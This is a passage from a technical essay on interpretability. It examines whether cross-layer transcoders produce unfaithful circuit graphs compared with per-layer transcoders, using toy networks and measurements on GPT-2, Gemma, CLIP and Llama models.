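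On the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, neuron $e$ receives $1+1-1=1$ and outputs 1, while $f$ receives $-3$ and outputs 0. Likewise, $g$ is 1 and $h$ is 0. In the second layer, $i$ is then $1+0+1+0-1=1$, which means true. If $d$ changes to $1$, $g$ drops to 0 and $i$ becomes $1+0+0+0-1=0$. Of the 16 possible inputs, four give the answer true.

This is a chain. Neuron $i$'s whole output depends on what the first layer wrote, because without it the neuron would receive $-1$ and stay at zero on every input. The output is also new, because each of the nine values from $a$ to $i$ has its own direction in the residual stream.

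The researchers recorded the inputs and outputs of both MLP layers on all 16 inputs and used Anthropic's method to train a JumpReLU CLT on them, with 32 features per layer. They rescaled the recorded values so that errors in the two layers would count equally. First-layer features can read only $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, while second-layer features can also read $e$ to $h$. For comparison, they trained a PLT on the same data.

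With enough features and sparsity pressure, the CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. In one trained CLT that the researchers examined in detail, only eight of the 32 first-layer features ever fired, about two of them on a typical input. Four correspond to the four true inputs, and each writes the intermediate results and the final answer together. Each of the other four detects that one XOR is false and cancels the intermediate values that should be zero. Their decoders also push the final answer down, which offsets any stray contribution from the first four.

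The eight features amount to a lookup table. For the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, the graph runs from the inputs to one feature and then to the answer. It shows one step where the network takes two, and it places the AND in the first layer although the second layer computes it.

The PLT also reconstructed everything perfectly, but with a different solution. Its second-layer encoder has nonzero weights only for $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and fires only on the four true inputs, as the real neuron does. Like any PLT, it had to compute $i$ at the same layer as the network, but it could have read the original inputs there instead of the intermediate results. Reading the intermediate results helped because a single feature can detect a true input by reading $e$ to $h$, but not by reading only $a$ to $d$.

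### Erasing one intermediate result

Both transcoders reconstruct perfectly, but changing the stream between the layers can distinguish them. If we set $e$ to zero after the first layer writes it on the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$, the second-layer neuron receives $0+0+1+0-1=0$, and the answer changes from true to false.

| | Answer before | Answer after erasing $e$ | Nonlinear steps from input to answer |
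|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| PLT | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| CLT | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Erasing $e$ leaves the four intermediate values at $(0,0,1,0)$, the same values the network produces on the input $(1,1,1,-1)$. The PLT's second-layer feature reads only these values and does not fire on that input, so it does not fire here either. In the CLT, the first-layer feature for $(1,-1,1,-1)$ fired before the erasure and still writes the answer. The result could change only if a second-layer feature that never fired during training fired on this unfamiliar stream.

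*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes the same test more generally, reporting that cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the network. In true cross-layer superposition, the second layer would have kept making its own contribution after the cut. The paper takes this result as sufficient proof that the CLT is unfaithful, which is correct for this network.

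A single layer could compute this Boolean function, and the paper notes that the four features for the true inputs would be enough to build such a network. But anyone relying on the CLT's graph of the actual network would wrongly predict that removing $e$ leaves the answer unchanged.

### Whether the penalty made the CLT do it

The paper's title attributes the problem to incentives, so it matters whether the sparsity penalty explains this outcome. The network is small enough to count the alternatives. The counts below assume that a transcoder can add a constant offset to each output, so it needs no active feature on inputs where no neuron fires.

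The first alternative is to use the network's own five neurons as features. Each fires on a quarter of the inputs, so 1.25 features would be active on average. A complete lookup table would have one first-layer feature for each of the 12 inputs on which any neuron fires. One feature would be active on each of those inputs and none on the other four, for an average of 0.75.

Minimizing the number of active features alone would favor the complete table, which supports the claim that sparsity rewards merging. The trained CLT, however, averaged about two active features, so it was less sparse than the faithful solution as well as less faithful. The researchers had tuned the penalty to reach that average, so the setting allowed a solution with the right steps, but training did not find it.

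The penalty depends on activation strengths and decoder lengths as well as the count, so these averages don't show which solution had the lowest loss. They do show that a shortage of active features did not force the CLT to skip the second step. The CLT may have skipped it partly because all layers learn at once, and a first-layer feature that is already active can start writing the second layer's output before any second-layer feature becomes useful. Testing this conjecture would require a record of the features during training.

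### What sixteen inputs leave open

The CLT had 32 features per layer and only 16 inputs to fit, so it could memorize every case. The paper acknowledges this and adds that a lookup table may be infeasible in larger problems, which would force the transcoder to represent the real intermediate steps.

The researchers also tested only combinations of $+1$ and $-1$ as inputs. Georg Lange, who trained the CLTs, said it was an interesting idea to try others, such as fractions. But a transcoder can fail such a test even when its steps are right.

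A PLT's first-layer feature could compute $\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ in place of $e$. The two formulas agree on the 16 training inputs, where $a-b$ is always $-2$, 0 or 2. But on the input $(0.5,-0.5,1,-1)$, the real $e$ is 0 and the network's answer is 0, while the PLT's version of $e$ is 0.5 and its answer is $0.5+1-1=0.5$. The PLT has the right two steps in the right layers, but it gets this answer wrong because the training inputs don't determine where the threshold lies. Fractional inputs would therefore test how each transcoder behaves between the values it was trained on. The dispute is about whether the answer depends on $e$, which erasing $e$ tests.

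Setting the weights by hand makes the true steps certain, but a network trained on the same function might not have these steps. With four neurons for the true inputs, it could find the answer in its first layer, and a one-step graph would then be correct. The experiment shows what a CLT can do to a chain that exists, but not how many such chains there are in a trained language model. The nine separate directions are also unrealistic, since features in a real model overlap and a transcoder has to fit them with some error.

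The lack of attention probably makes merging easier, because all four inputs are at one position from the start. If the network computed each XOR at a different position, and attention carried only the two results to a third, no feature would have access to all four inputs. A CLT then could not skip the AND, even if doing so would lower the penalty.

### How large a lookup table can grow

As the example of 1+4 and 2+3 showed, no single feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Ameisen and colleagues call this limit the parallelogram constraint. If a feature's input is $p(x,y)=u(x)+v(y)$, then for any four numbers

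$$p(x,y)+p(z,w)=p(x,w)+p(z,y).$$

If both terms on the left exceed the feature's threshold, at least one term on the right must too. So a feature that fires on two combinations also fires on at least one of the combinations made by swapping a number between them. The same limit applies to the model's own neurons, because they also apply a nonlinearity to a sum.

The same reasoning explains why the Boolean CLT needed a separate feature for each true input. Exchanging the first entries of the true inputs $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,1,1,-1)$ gives $(-1,-1,1,-1)$ and $(1,1,1,-1)$, which are both false because their first two entries match. A feature that fires on both true inputs must also fire on at least one of these false ones. Any two true inputs differ in at least one pair, and exchanging the first entries of that pair always gives two false inputs. A feature that fires only on true inputs can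 therefore fire on just one of them.

One can calculate from this how the table would grow in a larger network, though a calculation can't replace an experiment. With ten XOR pairs instead of two, the hand-built design needs 20 neurons in the first layer and one in the second, which fires if all ten XORs hold. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ true inputs. A table whose features fire only on true inputs needs a separate feature for each, so it needs 1,024 features, compared with 21 neurons in the hand-built design.

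| XOR pairs | Neurons in the two-step network | Features in a table of true inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 21 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 41 | 1,048,576 |

Anthropic's ten-million-feature CLT could spare 1,024 features for one function, but a table for 20 pairs would take up about a tenth of it.

The growth is not inevitable, because features may also fire on false inputs if others cancel what they write. With cancellation, three features are enough for any number of pairs. Write the inputs of pair $k$ as $x_k$ and $y_k$, with $k$ running from 0 to 9. Half their sum is 0 if they differ and $\pm1$ if they match. Now combine the pairs with weights that are powers of three:

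$$z=\sum_{k=0}^{9}3^{k}\,\frac{x_k+y_k}{2}.$$

Each power of three is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones, so $z$ is zero only if every pair differs. The expression

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z+1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$$

equals 1 when $z=0$ and 0 at every other whole number. Three features that read at the first layer can therefore write the second layer's answer exactly.

Training is unlikely to settle on this solution. The largest weight on a pair is $3^9=19{,}683$, and activations in the tens of thousands have to cancel almost perfectly to leave a 0 or a 1. More importantly, the solution is not sparse. Each of the three features fires on nearly half of all inputs, so together they add about 1.5 to the average number of active features. A second-layer feature that matches the network's true steps fires on one input in 1,024 and adds only about 0.001, so the sparsity penalty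 here favours the right number of steps by a wide margin.

The Boolean result doesn't automatically extend to long conjunctions of conditions, because a table becomes too large, cancellation keeps too many features active, and skipping a step that rarely occurs saves little. In the original network, the second step occurs on a quarter of all inputs, so skipping it is unusually worthwhile.

Arithmetic in a real model falls between these extremes. Ameisen and colleagues counted 2,931 features that were prominent on two-digit addition in their 18-layer model. Their test set had 10,000 addition problems, so the CLT did not store one feature per problem. It did use many narrow features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues regard this as a serious inefficiency. They suspect that the model represents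 numbers geometrically and adds them by simple transformations, which a table of such cases misses. They think transcoders would probably need "an astronomical number of features" to capture everything a model computes.

That estimate limits how much a CLT can tabulate, but a CLT could still tabulate the most common combinations. Training text is far from uniform, and a few combinations may account for much of it. If one of the 1,024 true inputs in the ten-pair network made up 5% of the data, a single feature for that input could replace the 11 that a faithful transcoder would activate, ten for the XORs and one for the AND. A second toy network shows that ordinary transcoders respond to repetition in this way.

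### A transcoder that memorizes what the model did not

Olah's network has one layer and returns the absolute value of each number in its input. It does so with two neurons per number:

$$y_j=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_j).$$

Each number activates at most one of the two neurons and doesn't affect the output for any other number. In the basic version of the data, nonzero numbers are random values between $-1$ and 1, and most numbers are zero if the density is set low. A transcoder trained on this data recovers the network's own neurons almost exactly.

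Olah then made one input recur. The point $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$ appeared in a fixed share of the training data. At 5 percent, the transcoder formed an extra feature that recognizes the whole point and writes the whole answer:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b).$$

The transcoder also kept features for the first three numbers, but rotated their encoder directions so that they no longer fired on $p$. The network treats $p$ like any other input, but the transcoder memorized it because one active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three.

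The feature can give the wrong output for inputs near $p$. Let $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, values chosen here for convenience. On $p$, $p\cdot x$ is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and its output is correct. If the first input falls to 0.8, the network returns $(0.8,1,1)$ for the first three outputs, but the feature's activation falls to 0.8 and it writes $(0.8,0.8,0.8)$. The transcoder therefore makes the second and third outputs depend on the first input, although they don't in the network.

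Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that the product of the two governed whether such features appeared. Both were necessary. Without repetition there is nothing worth memorizing, and without a penalty the three ordinary features cost nothing extra. (A further training term that matches the transcoder's local responses to the network's removed the feature.)

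This network has no second layer, so the transcoder can't have merged two steps or moved one to an earlier layer. It gets wrong which inputs caused which outputs. A PLT therefore can't be treated as ground truth for a language model, even though it can't write to later layers. If a phrase recurs often in the training data, a PLT may learn a feature for the whole phrase where the model handles each word separately. A CLT may learn such a feature too, and in a CLT the feature can also write to the outputs of later layers.

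The comparison between PLTs and CLTs on the two toy networks is still uneven. The PLT's design gives it an advantage when the two transcoders disagree about which layer computes something, but not when they disagree about whether a feature is general or specific to a memorized text.

### How close per-layer transcoders come

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides a less artificial test than either toy. It uses a controlled model in which researchers know the true vectors that the MLP features write. Transcoders recovered these vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.709, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.465 for the decoders of sparse autoencoders. The transcoders also had lower reconstruction error, 0.01 against 0.038. The ranking held for several variants of the training method, each with three random starts.

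The paper attributes the difference to the transcoder's task, which is to imitate what the MLP does to its input. A sparse autoencoder only has to reproduce the vector it receives, and it can do so with convenient but false features. This supports the idea that learning to imitate a computation brings a dictionary closer to the true mechanism. The match is only partial, however, since a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

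In real models the true features are unknown, but researchers can compare how a transcoder and the MLP respond to tiny changes in the input. The table of all these responses is the layer's Jacobian. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how well the transcoder's Jacobian aligned with the MLP's for six published per-layer transcoders of Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, all six scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a sparse selection of the model's own neurons. Nearly all of the transcoders' agreement with the MLP came from features that closely resemble single neurons.

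Lindsey and colleagues made a similar comparison on Anthropic's 18-layer model and found that transcoders seemed to become less faithful by this measure as they grew. Part of the reason is that a transcoder with $k$ active features can respond to small changes in at most $k$ independent directions, while an MLP layer can respond in many more. Olah cautions against aiming for a perfect match, because some of the MLP's small responses are probably by-products of superposition and not part of any mechanism worth explaining. A low score is therefore weaker evidence against a transcoder than a failed erasure, which shows directly that the transcoder's output does not depend on the intermediate result the original network used to produce it.

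## Measurements of depth and path length in language models

Nobody knows the true steps in a trained language model, but researchers can train a CLT and a set of PLTs on it and compare them over many inputs. If CLTs often merge dependent steps, CLT features should read at earlier layers than PLT features, and CLT paths should be shorter. Both predictions hold, but both would also hold if the CLT removed only repetitions.

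### The layers at which features are active

The better controlled of the critics' two comparisons, in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, uses GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model with 12 layers. The critics trained a JumpReLU CLT and a set of PLTs on 100 million tokens of web text. Both had 10,000 features per layer, with sparsity tuned so that about 12 to 15 features per layer were active on each token. PLTs can be trained separately, but the critics trained them jointly on a single summed loss, as a CLT requires, so joint training can't explain a difference between the two.

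In the CLT, L0 was often more than three times as high at layer 0 as at later layers, and the late layers were especially sparse. The PLTs had a similar L0 at every layer, so the unevenness appears only when features can write to later layers. GPT-2's first layer therefore doesn't itself need unusually many features.

A short calculation shows how much of it repetition alone could produce. Suppose the PLTs have $K$ active features at every layer. None of those at layer 0 can repeat an earlier feature, because there is no earlier layer. At each later layer, let a share $r$ of the active features repeat something already written. A CLT that merges only these repeats still has $K$ active features at layer 0 but $(1-r)K$ at later layers, so the ratio is

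$$\frac{K}{(1-r)K}=\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

The ratio reaches 3 when two thirds of the later features are repeats. That much repetition is high but isn't absurd for a model that keeps strengthening its earlier results. Without a measurement of $r$ in GPT-2, the threefold ratio could occur whether the CLT merged many real steps or none.

The critics recommend treating an uneven L0 across layers as the most direct warning sign of merged steps. They consider the evidence particularly strong when a layer has clearly active neurons but no active CLT features. In their Boolean network, the CLT had indeed merged steps. But a layer that only amplifies earlier results also has active neurons, and a CLT can describe it without any features that read from that layer. An uneven L0 is therefore a good reason to examine what the later layers do, but it is not enough to establish that steps were merged.

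### Which features support the output

The second comparison concerns the features that push a model towards its answer. The critics ran prompts through two replacement models of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 26 layers. A third of the prompts were memorized passages such as the MIT software license, a third were written by hand, and a third were sentences from news articles, Wikipedia and other web pages.

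For each graph, they summed the positive weights of edges that start at features in layers 0 to $n$, then divided by the total for all layers. This gives the fraction of the support for the model's top answer that comes from features reading at layer $n$ or earlier. Calculating it for every $n$ gives a curve that rises to 1 at the last layer.

The PLT's curve rose in a roughly straight line. The CLT's curve jumped at layer 1, and nearly all the support came from layers 0 and 1. Those two layers would provide about 8 percent of the support if it were spread evenly.

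This difference is much larger than the one in GPT-2, but the experiment has weaker controls. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski trained the CLT, while the PLTs came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, so the two dictionaries differ in how they were trained as well as in whether features can write to later layers. The critics' write-up also gives the number of prompts as 60 in the text and 45 in a figure caption. The curves pool all three groups of prompts, although the theory predicts more merging for memorized passages than for new sentences. Leaving out negative edges could distort the curves too. If some early features add 10 to the answer's score and others subtract 8, the early layers are credited with 10 rather than 2.

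A more basic difficulty in comparing the curves is that the CLT's curve counts all of a feature's writes at the layer where the feature reads. In the Dallas sketch, the PLT assigns half the support for "Austin" to layer 2 and half to layer 3. The CLT that keeps the Texas step assigns all of it to layer 2, so its curve rises earlier than the PLT's even though this CLT has the right number of steps.

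The PLT's straight line mostly reflects how strongly each MLP layer pushes towards the answer. Any accurate set of PLTs has to reproduce this, because it is a property of the original model. But a layer can push hard towards an answer that an earlier layer has already computed, so the line is also limited evidence of where the model first computes the answer.

A model may repeat a result at later layers because the residual stream grows, so a result written only once makes up a smaller and smaller share of it. Suppose the stream grows by a tenth at each layer and the model keeps one concept at a constant share. The first of 18 layers writes one unit of the concept. By the last layer the stream is about five times as long ($1.1^{17}\approx5.05$), so the later layers must add about four more units. A PLT curve would place about four fifths of the concept in these later layers, which only repeated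 it, while a CLT curve could place all of it in the first layer, where the model computed it.

However, amplification can't easily explain the whole jump in Gemma. Removing repeats moves the credit back only to the layer where a concept first appears, so if repetition explained the whole jump, nearly everything that favours the answer would have to be in the stream by layer 1, after two rounds of attention. That might be true of a stock phrase, but it is hard to believe of a varied set of prompts, especially since Lindsey and colleagues found that the same model activates Texas features before "say Austin" features on the Dallas prompt.

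Merged steps would explain the rest of the jump, but there is at least one other possible explanation. The critics report that some early CLT features in one of their graphs fire unconditionally. Such a feature acts more like a constant added to every prediction than a step in computing a particular one. If these features supply much of the early support, the curve overstates how much computation the CLT has moved to earlier layers. One could check this by subtracting each feature's average contribution over many unrelated prompts before drawing the curve. The paper calls its evidence from language models "preliminary".

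### Separating where features read from where they write

A study of image models avoids part of this difficulty by recording both layers. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's image network is a 12-layer transformer. Each of its tokens represents a small patch of the image, except for one extra token, called [CLS], which collects a summary of the whole image.

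For every pair of layers, the researchers calculated how much of the CLT's output at layer $j$ comes from features that read at layer $i$. If $c_{i\to j}$ is the vector those features contribute, the score for one token is

$$\frac{c_{i\to j}\cdot\hat{y}^{\,j}}{\lVert\hat{y}^{\,j}\rVert^{2}}.$$

For each layer $j$, the scores add up to 1, although a score can be negative if one group of features opposes the rest. A PLT would always have a score of 1 for $i=j$, since its features can only write to their own layer.

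On the image patches, features that read at a layer accounted for most of the CLT's output at that layer. Neighbouring layers contributed a little, and layer 0 contributed a noticeable share at every layer. On the [CLS] token, contributions were spread across many layers, and several early layers contributed at least as much to the final layer's output as the final layer's own features did.

The patch result shows that a CLT that is free to write ahead doesn't necessarily do so on a large scale. It doesn't directly answer the critics, though, because the incentive to write ahead may have been weaker. A CLT can reduce the penalty that the critics used for GPT-2 by leaving a later layer's features unused. It gains nothing by doing this under two of the three sparsity rules that the researchers tried, because those rules allow each token up to 128 active features at every layer, however many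 are active elsewhere.

Chatzoudis and colleagues interpret the [CLS] pattern as a summary that the model gathers over many layers. The scores would look the same if early features predicted late outputs that the model actually computes in several steps. Early features that are always active could also contribute to the pattern. [CLS] starts as the same vector for every image, so part of what later layers write there may hardly vary between images. The CLT's formula in the paper has no constant term for this part, so the always-active features could supply it.

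The researchers also tested the scores by removing parts of the CLT's prediction for the final layer. On a set of images from 100 categories, removing the highest-scoring source layer lowered accuracy from 80.5 to 74.9 percent, while keeping only the top four of the 12 source layers gave 80.6 percent. They conclude that the scores are faithful. But the test removes terms from the CLT's own sum, so it shows which terms the prediction needs, and a CLT that had merged steps could also pass it.

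### How long the paths are

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic measure path length directly by counting edges, so a path from a token through one feature to the output has length 2. To average the lengths of the paths in a graph, they take the absolute value of each edge weight and scale the weights of the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. A path's strength is the product of its scaled edge weights, and stronger paths count more in the average.

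Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 for a CLT and 3.7 for PLTs, each with ten million features. A path from a token to the output therefore passes through about 1.3 features in the CLT's graph and 2.7 in the PLTs' graph. These averages appear to cover the paths for a single prompt about capital cities, not a dataset, because they are given beside links to two graphs of that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also compared path lengths over a set of ordinary text prompts, and they consider shorter paths one of the most important advantages of CLTs.

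The capital prompt is a favourable example for the view that CLTs mainly remove duplicates, because its PLT graph contains the seven Copenhagen features in a row. But the Dallas sketch shows that a shorter average path can't establish whether a CLT removed only duplicates or also a real step. The PLT has two equally strong paths, of lengths 3 and 4, so its average is 3.5. The CLT that keeps Texas has an average of 3, which is half an edge shorter because the repetition is gone. The CLT that merges Texas has an average of 2, because it also loses a real step.

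### Why shorter paths raise the scores

Defenders of CLTs can point out that their graphs also account for more of the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens rather than ending at an error node. The completeness score, which gives partial credit, is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged across nodes with more weight on influential ones.

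In the group's example, the CLT has a replacement score of 0.61 and the PLT 0.37. These numbers also appear beside graphs of a single prompt, but the group reports that moving from PLTs to CLTs brought its biggest improvement on a set of prompts. The completeness scores in the example are almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78.

It may seem odd that two graphs with such similar completeness differ so much in replacement score. The reason is that errors enter at every node along a path, so a longer path loses more. Suppose that in the Dallas sketch errors provide a fifth of the input to every node that can receive them. (The first layer's feature can't, because no MLP comes before it.) The replacement scores are then as follows:

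| Transcoder | Average path length without errors | Replacement score with errors |
|---|---|---|
| PLT | 3.5 | 0.58 |
| CLT that keeps Texas | 3 | 0.64 |
| CLT that merges Texas | 2 | 0.80 |

The transcoder with the wrong number of steps gets the highest score, although the errors at each node are no smaller.

The same arithmetic roughly reproduces Anthropic's figures. If a share $c$ of each node's input comes from features or tokens, a path of length $\ell$ keeps about $c^{\ell}$ of its influence. This gives $0.80^{2.3}\approx0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7}\approx0.40$ for the PLT, compared with reported scores of 0.61 and 0.37. If the CLT kept its completeness but had the PLT's longer paths, its score would be about 0.44. This estimate is rough because the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts, but it suggests that most of the CLT's advantage in this example comes from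 its shorter paths.

That advantage helps anyone who wants to trace an answer back to the prompt. If the missing nodes were only repetitions, the higher score is also justified. But the score isn't independent evidence that the shorter paths are correct, because merging real steps also raises it.

With the same number of features, Anthropic's CLT replacement models matched the original model's next-token prediction more often than its PLT replacement models did. In a replacement model, errors at one layer disturb the input to the next. But a feature at the first MLP layer reads the residual stream before any replaced MLP has written to it. If that feature also supplies the outputs of much later layers, those outputs depend less on the disturbed stream. A replacement model can therefore match the original more closely by computing early what the original computes late.

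The replacement-score advantage that Lindsey and colleagues found on GPT-2 also held on Llama 3.2 1B. On GPT-2, they used 260 selected prompts to compare PLTs with about 131,000 features per layer to CLTs with about 33,000, so that the numbers of parameters matched.

One of their variants comes closer to distinguishing the two explanations. It gives each PLT a skip connection, a linear map from the MLP's input directly to its output, with no sparsity penalty. If CLTs do better mainly because later layers pass on earlier results linearly, this map should capture much of the benefit without using any features. On GPT-2, it reduced the reconstruction error but generally didn't improve the replacement score. On Llama, it gave some improvement, but less than a CLT did.

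Simple linear repetition therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole advantage, but merged steps don't necessarily explain the rest. A single linear map applies to every token, so it can't strengthen only the active concepts, whereas a CLT feature can. Lindsey and colleagues also suspect that skip connections carry errors forward from earlier layers, which would lower the score for a different reason. They leave open what cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model.

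Their work also shows that a transcoder can improve on one of the usual measures of quality while getting worse on another. They trained one set of skip PLTs further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two (a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ) fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score became slightly worse, from 0.723 to 0.705. Neither measure is therefore a safe guide to something as specific as the number of steps in a model's computation.

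### Whether per-layer transcoders are a fair yardstick

All these comparisons use PLTs as the reference, but PLTs also make mistakes. The absolute-value network showed that a PLT can memorize a common input that the original network handles piece by piece. The PLTs in the Gemma comparison also may not be especially good. Shi and colleagues note that the Gemma Scope release reported worse results for its transcoders than for sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs at all six layers tested in Gemma 2 2B.

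The October 2026 study *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compared the features of 13 published PLTs with the neurons of the models they were made for. The models were from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and the PLTs included newer Gemma Scope transcoders. The study calls a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both point in nearly the same direction as those of one neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features accounted for almost none of the activity in the early layers but more than half of it from the middle of the model on.

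At layer 22 of the same model, the transcoder's responses to tiny input changes had an alignment of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone also had an alignment of about 0.3, while the remaining features had about 0.05.

Many of the other features may not appear in a second PLT. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had about 256,000 features, only about 20,000 of them had a close match in the other transcoder, and these made up about a fifth of the activity. More than half of the matched features were neuron features. Increasing each transcoder to a million features raised the number of matches only to about 22,000.

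In the dispute over depth, PLT features that match a neuron are much better evidence than those that don't. These neuron features made up at least 40 percent of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder tested except one, and at most a third in the early layers. If a PLT graph contains a late neuron feature that the CLT's graph lacks, then the model very probably has something active at that layer for the CLT to explain, though the neuron might only be amplifying an earlier result. If the late feature matches no neuron, an analyst should at least check whether it reappears in another PLT before concluding that the CLT skipped it.

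PLTs remain the better reference for location, but they are less reliable for the number of steps. Their most obvious error is to count amplifications as steps. A CLT's most likely error is to undercount. When the two disagree, the true number of steps will often lie between their counts. However, if a PLT feature reads the original input instead of the intermediate result, even the PLT's path is too short.

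The neuron study also includes a preliminary test of two CLTs, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature used its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 depending on the layer and model. The CLTs also had a distinct group of neuron features that wrote little to later layers.

The researchers take this as a sign that cross-layer connections don't follow the original model's computation, but real cross-layer superposition would also produce this result. For instance, the correct CLT feature for the forty date-detecting neurons should write to both layers without closely resembling any one neuron. A comparison with groups of neurons spread over several layers would be more decisive.

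## Single behaviours traced with two kinds of transcoder

An analyst can't tell from averages over many prompts whether a CLT has merged distinct steps or only removed repetition. On a single prompt, the analyst can name the missing step, such as "Texas", and look for it in the original model. But few published studies trace the same prompt with both a CLT and PLTs, so for some of the best-known cases, the CLT's graph can be checked only against other kinds of evidence.

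### Copenhagen and Denmark

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' PLT graph has seven Copenhagen features in a row and a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. Their CLT graph has neither, and they say this graph is unfaithful if the model also has the loop.

The path of seven is probably amplification, which the CLT correctly omits. The loop is different because the edge from Denmark back to Copenhagen means that the late Copenhagen signal partly depends on a result the model has just computed.

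A PLT could also show such an edge by mistake. In most text that mentions Copenhagen, the model presumably represents Denmark soon afterwards, so the two directions are usually present together in the middle layers. A PLT's Copenhagen feature can then learn to read a little of the Denmark direction, even if the model's own neurons read only Copenhagen. Text about the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics might help separate the two, if the model represents Denmark only weakly there.

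Erasing Denmark partway through the model would be a more direct test. Suppose each layer adds half of the current Denmark signal to Copenhagen, and half of the current Copenhagen signal to Denmark. If Copenhagen starts at 1 and Denmark at 0, Copenhagen reaches 1.75 after three layers. If we erase Denmark after the first layer, Copenhagen reaches only 1.25. If Copenhagen had been strengthening itself instead, the erasure would leave it at 1.75. A CLT that writes all of the later Copenhagen signal from layer 1 also predicts 1.75, so it would be wrong about a model with the loop.

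Until someone runs this test on the real model, the case shows only that the two tools disagree. The disagreement matters a good deal for removing one of the two concepts, though little for explaining why the model answered "Denmark".

### The MIT license

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* makes a more detailed comparison. The critics gave Gemma-2-2B the text of the MIT license, which the model has memorized, up to the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The next word in the license is "sell".

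In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine on the word "or". One group promotes any form of "sell", including "sold" and "sale". The other fires in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs in that form, such as "build" and "install". Together they bring the probability of "sell" close to 100 percent. The "sell" group gets its input from features that recognize the "and/or" construction and the software-license setting, and directly from words specific to this license. The critics conclude that general grammar always contributes, and that a few memorized features make up the difference between what grammar predicts and what the license says.

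The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and another that fires on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But both get most of their input from features at layers 0 and 1, which either identify single words or fire on every input. The critics found no counterpart to the present-tense group. From this graph alone, one would conclude that the model looks the passage up and uses no grammar.

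To test whether the present-tense features are general, the critics had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The features fired in the expected places on 11 of the 20 lists and on none of the controls. If 11 activations fell at random among the 40 prompts, the chance that all of them would land on verb lists is about 1 in 14,000. So the features are not specific to the license, but they missed nine of the lists, which suggests that "lists of present-tense verbs" describes them only roughly.

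The critics also steered the features, meaning they changed the features' strength while the original model ran. When they steered with a factor of −0.7, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same features fired on an invented license with a similar list of verbs, and steering them again moved the prediction from the present tense to participles such as "publishing" and "licensing".

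The steering result is less informative than the activation test. The two features the critics steered are in layers 22 and 25, and layer 25 is the model's last, so whatever a feature writes there goes almost straight to the output. Subtracting a vector that favours "sell" over "selling" will favour "selling", however the model produced that vector. The experiment shows that steering can change the verb's form in the output without changing the verb, but not that the model computed the form at layer 22.

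It is also unclear how much this case bears on the number of steps. According to the critics, the present-tense features connect directly to the verbs in the prompt, so this part of the PLT graph has just one feature between the prompt and the output. A CLT feature at layer 1 that promoted the same verbs would give a path of the same length. So for the grammar, the two graphs disagree about the layer and about how general the mechanism is. The PLT graph is deeper only on the way to the "sell" group.

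The critics think the CLT missed a middle-layer feature here because its sparsity penalty rewards solutions that leave such features out, rather than by chance. They say they are working on more case studies to support this. They also concede that the CLT could be right. Gemma may look the passage up, in which case the PLT shows intermediate structure that Gemma doesn't have.

Anyone with the trained CLT could check whether it missed a feature or merged it by looking at the error terms for layers 22 and 25. The CLT is trained to reproduce everything these layers write, including whatever favours the present tense. If it has no feature for this, that part of the output ends up in the error terms. If it has merged the step, early features write that part and the errors stay small.

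The critics also mention that CLTs fail on memorized sequences, which ought to be the simplest, and say they can't yet explain why. This failure fits a missed feature better than a lookup table, because a CLT that had stored the license as a lookup table should do well on it.

The CLT may also have a general present-tense feature that doesn't fire on the MIT license because a license feature fires instead. This is called feature absorption, and tracing the invented license with the CLT would reveal it, since no memorized feature should fire there. Or the CLT may have several narrow features where the PLT has one general one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no CLT feature that fired on all twelve. The features also seemed to become less general as the CLT grew. An analyst who searches one graph for a single present-tense feature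 could easily overlook several narrow ones.

The activation test favours the PLT graph, because it indicates that Gemma uses some of the same mechanisms on the license and on other text. This is the point that matters most for predicting the model's behaviour. The evidence doesn't yet show that the CLT gave a different answer because it merged a step.

### Greater-than in GPT-2

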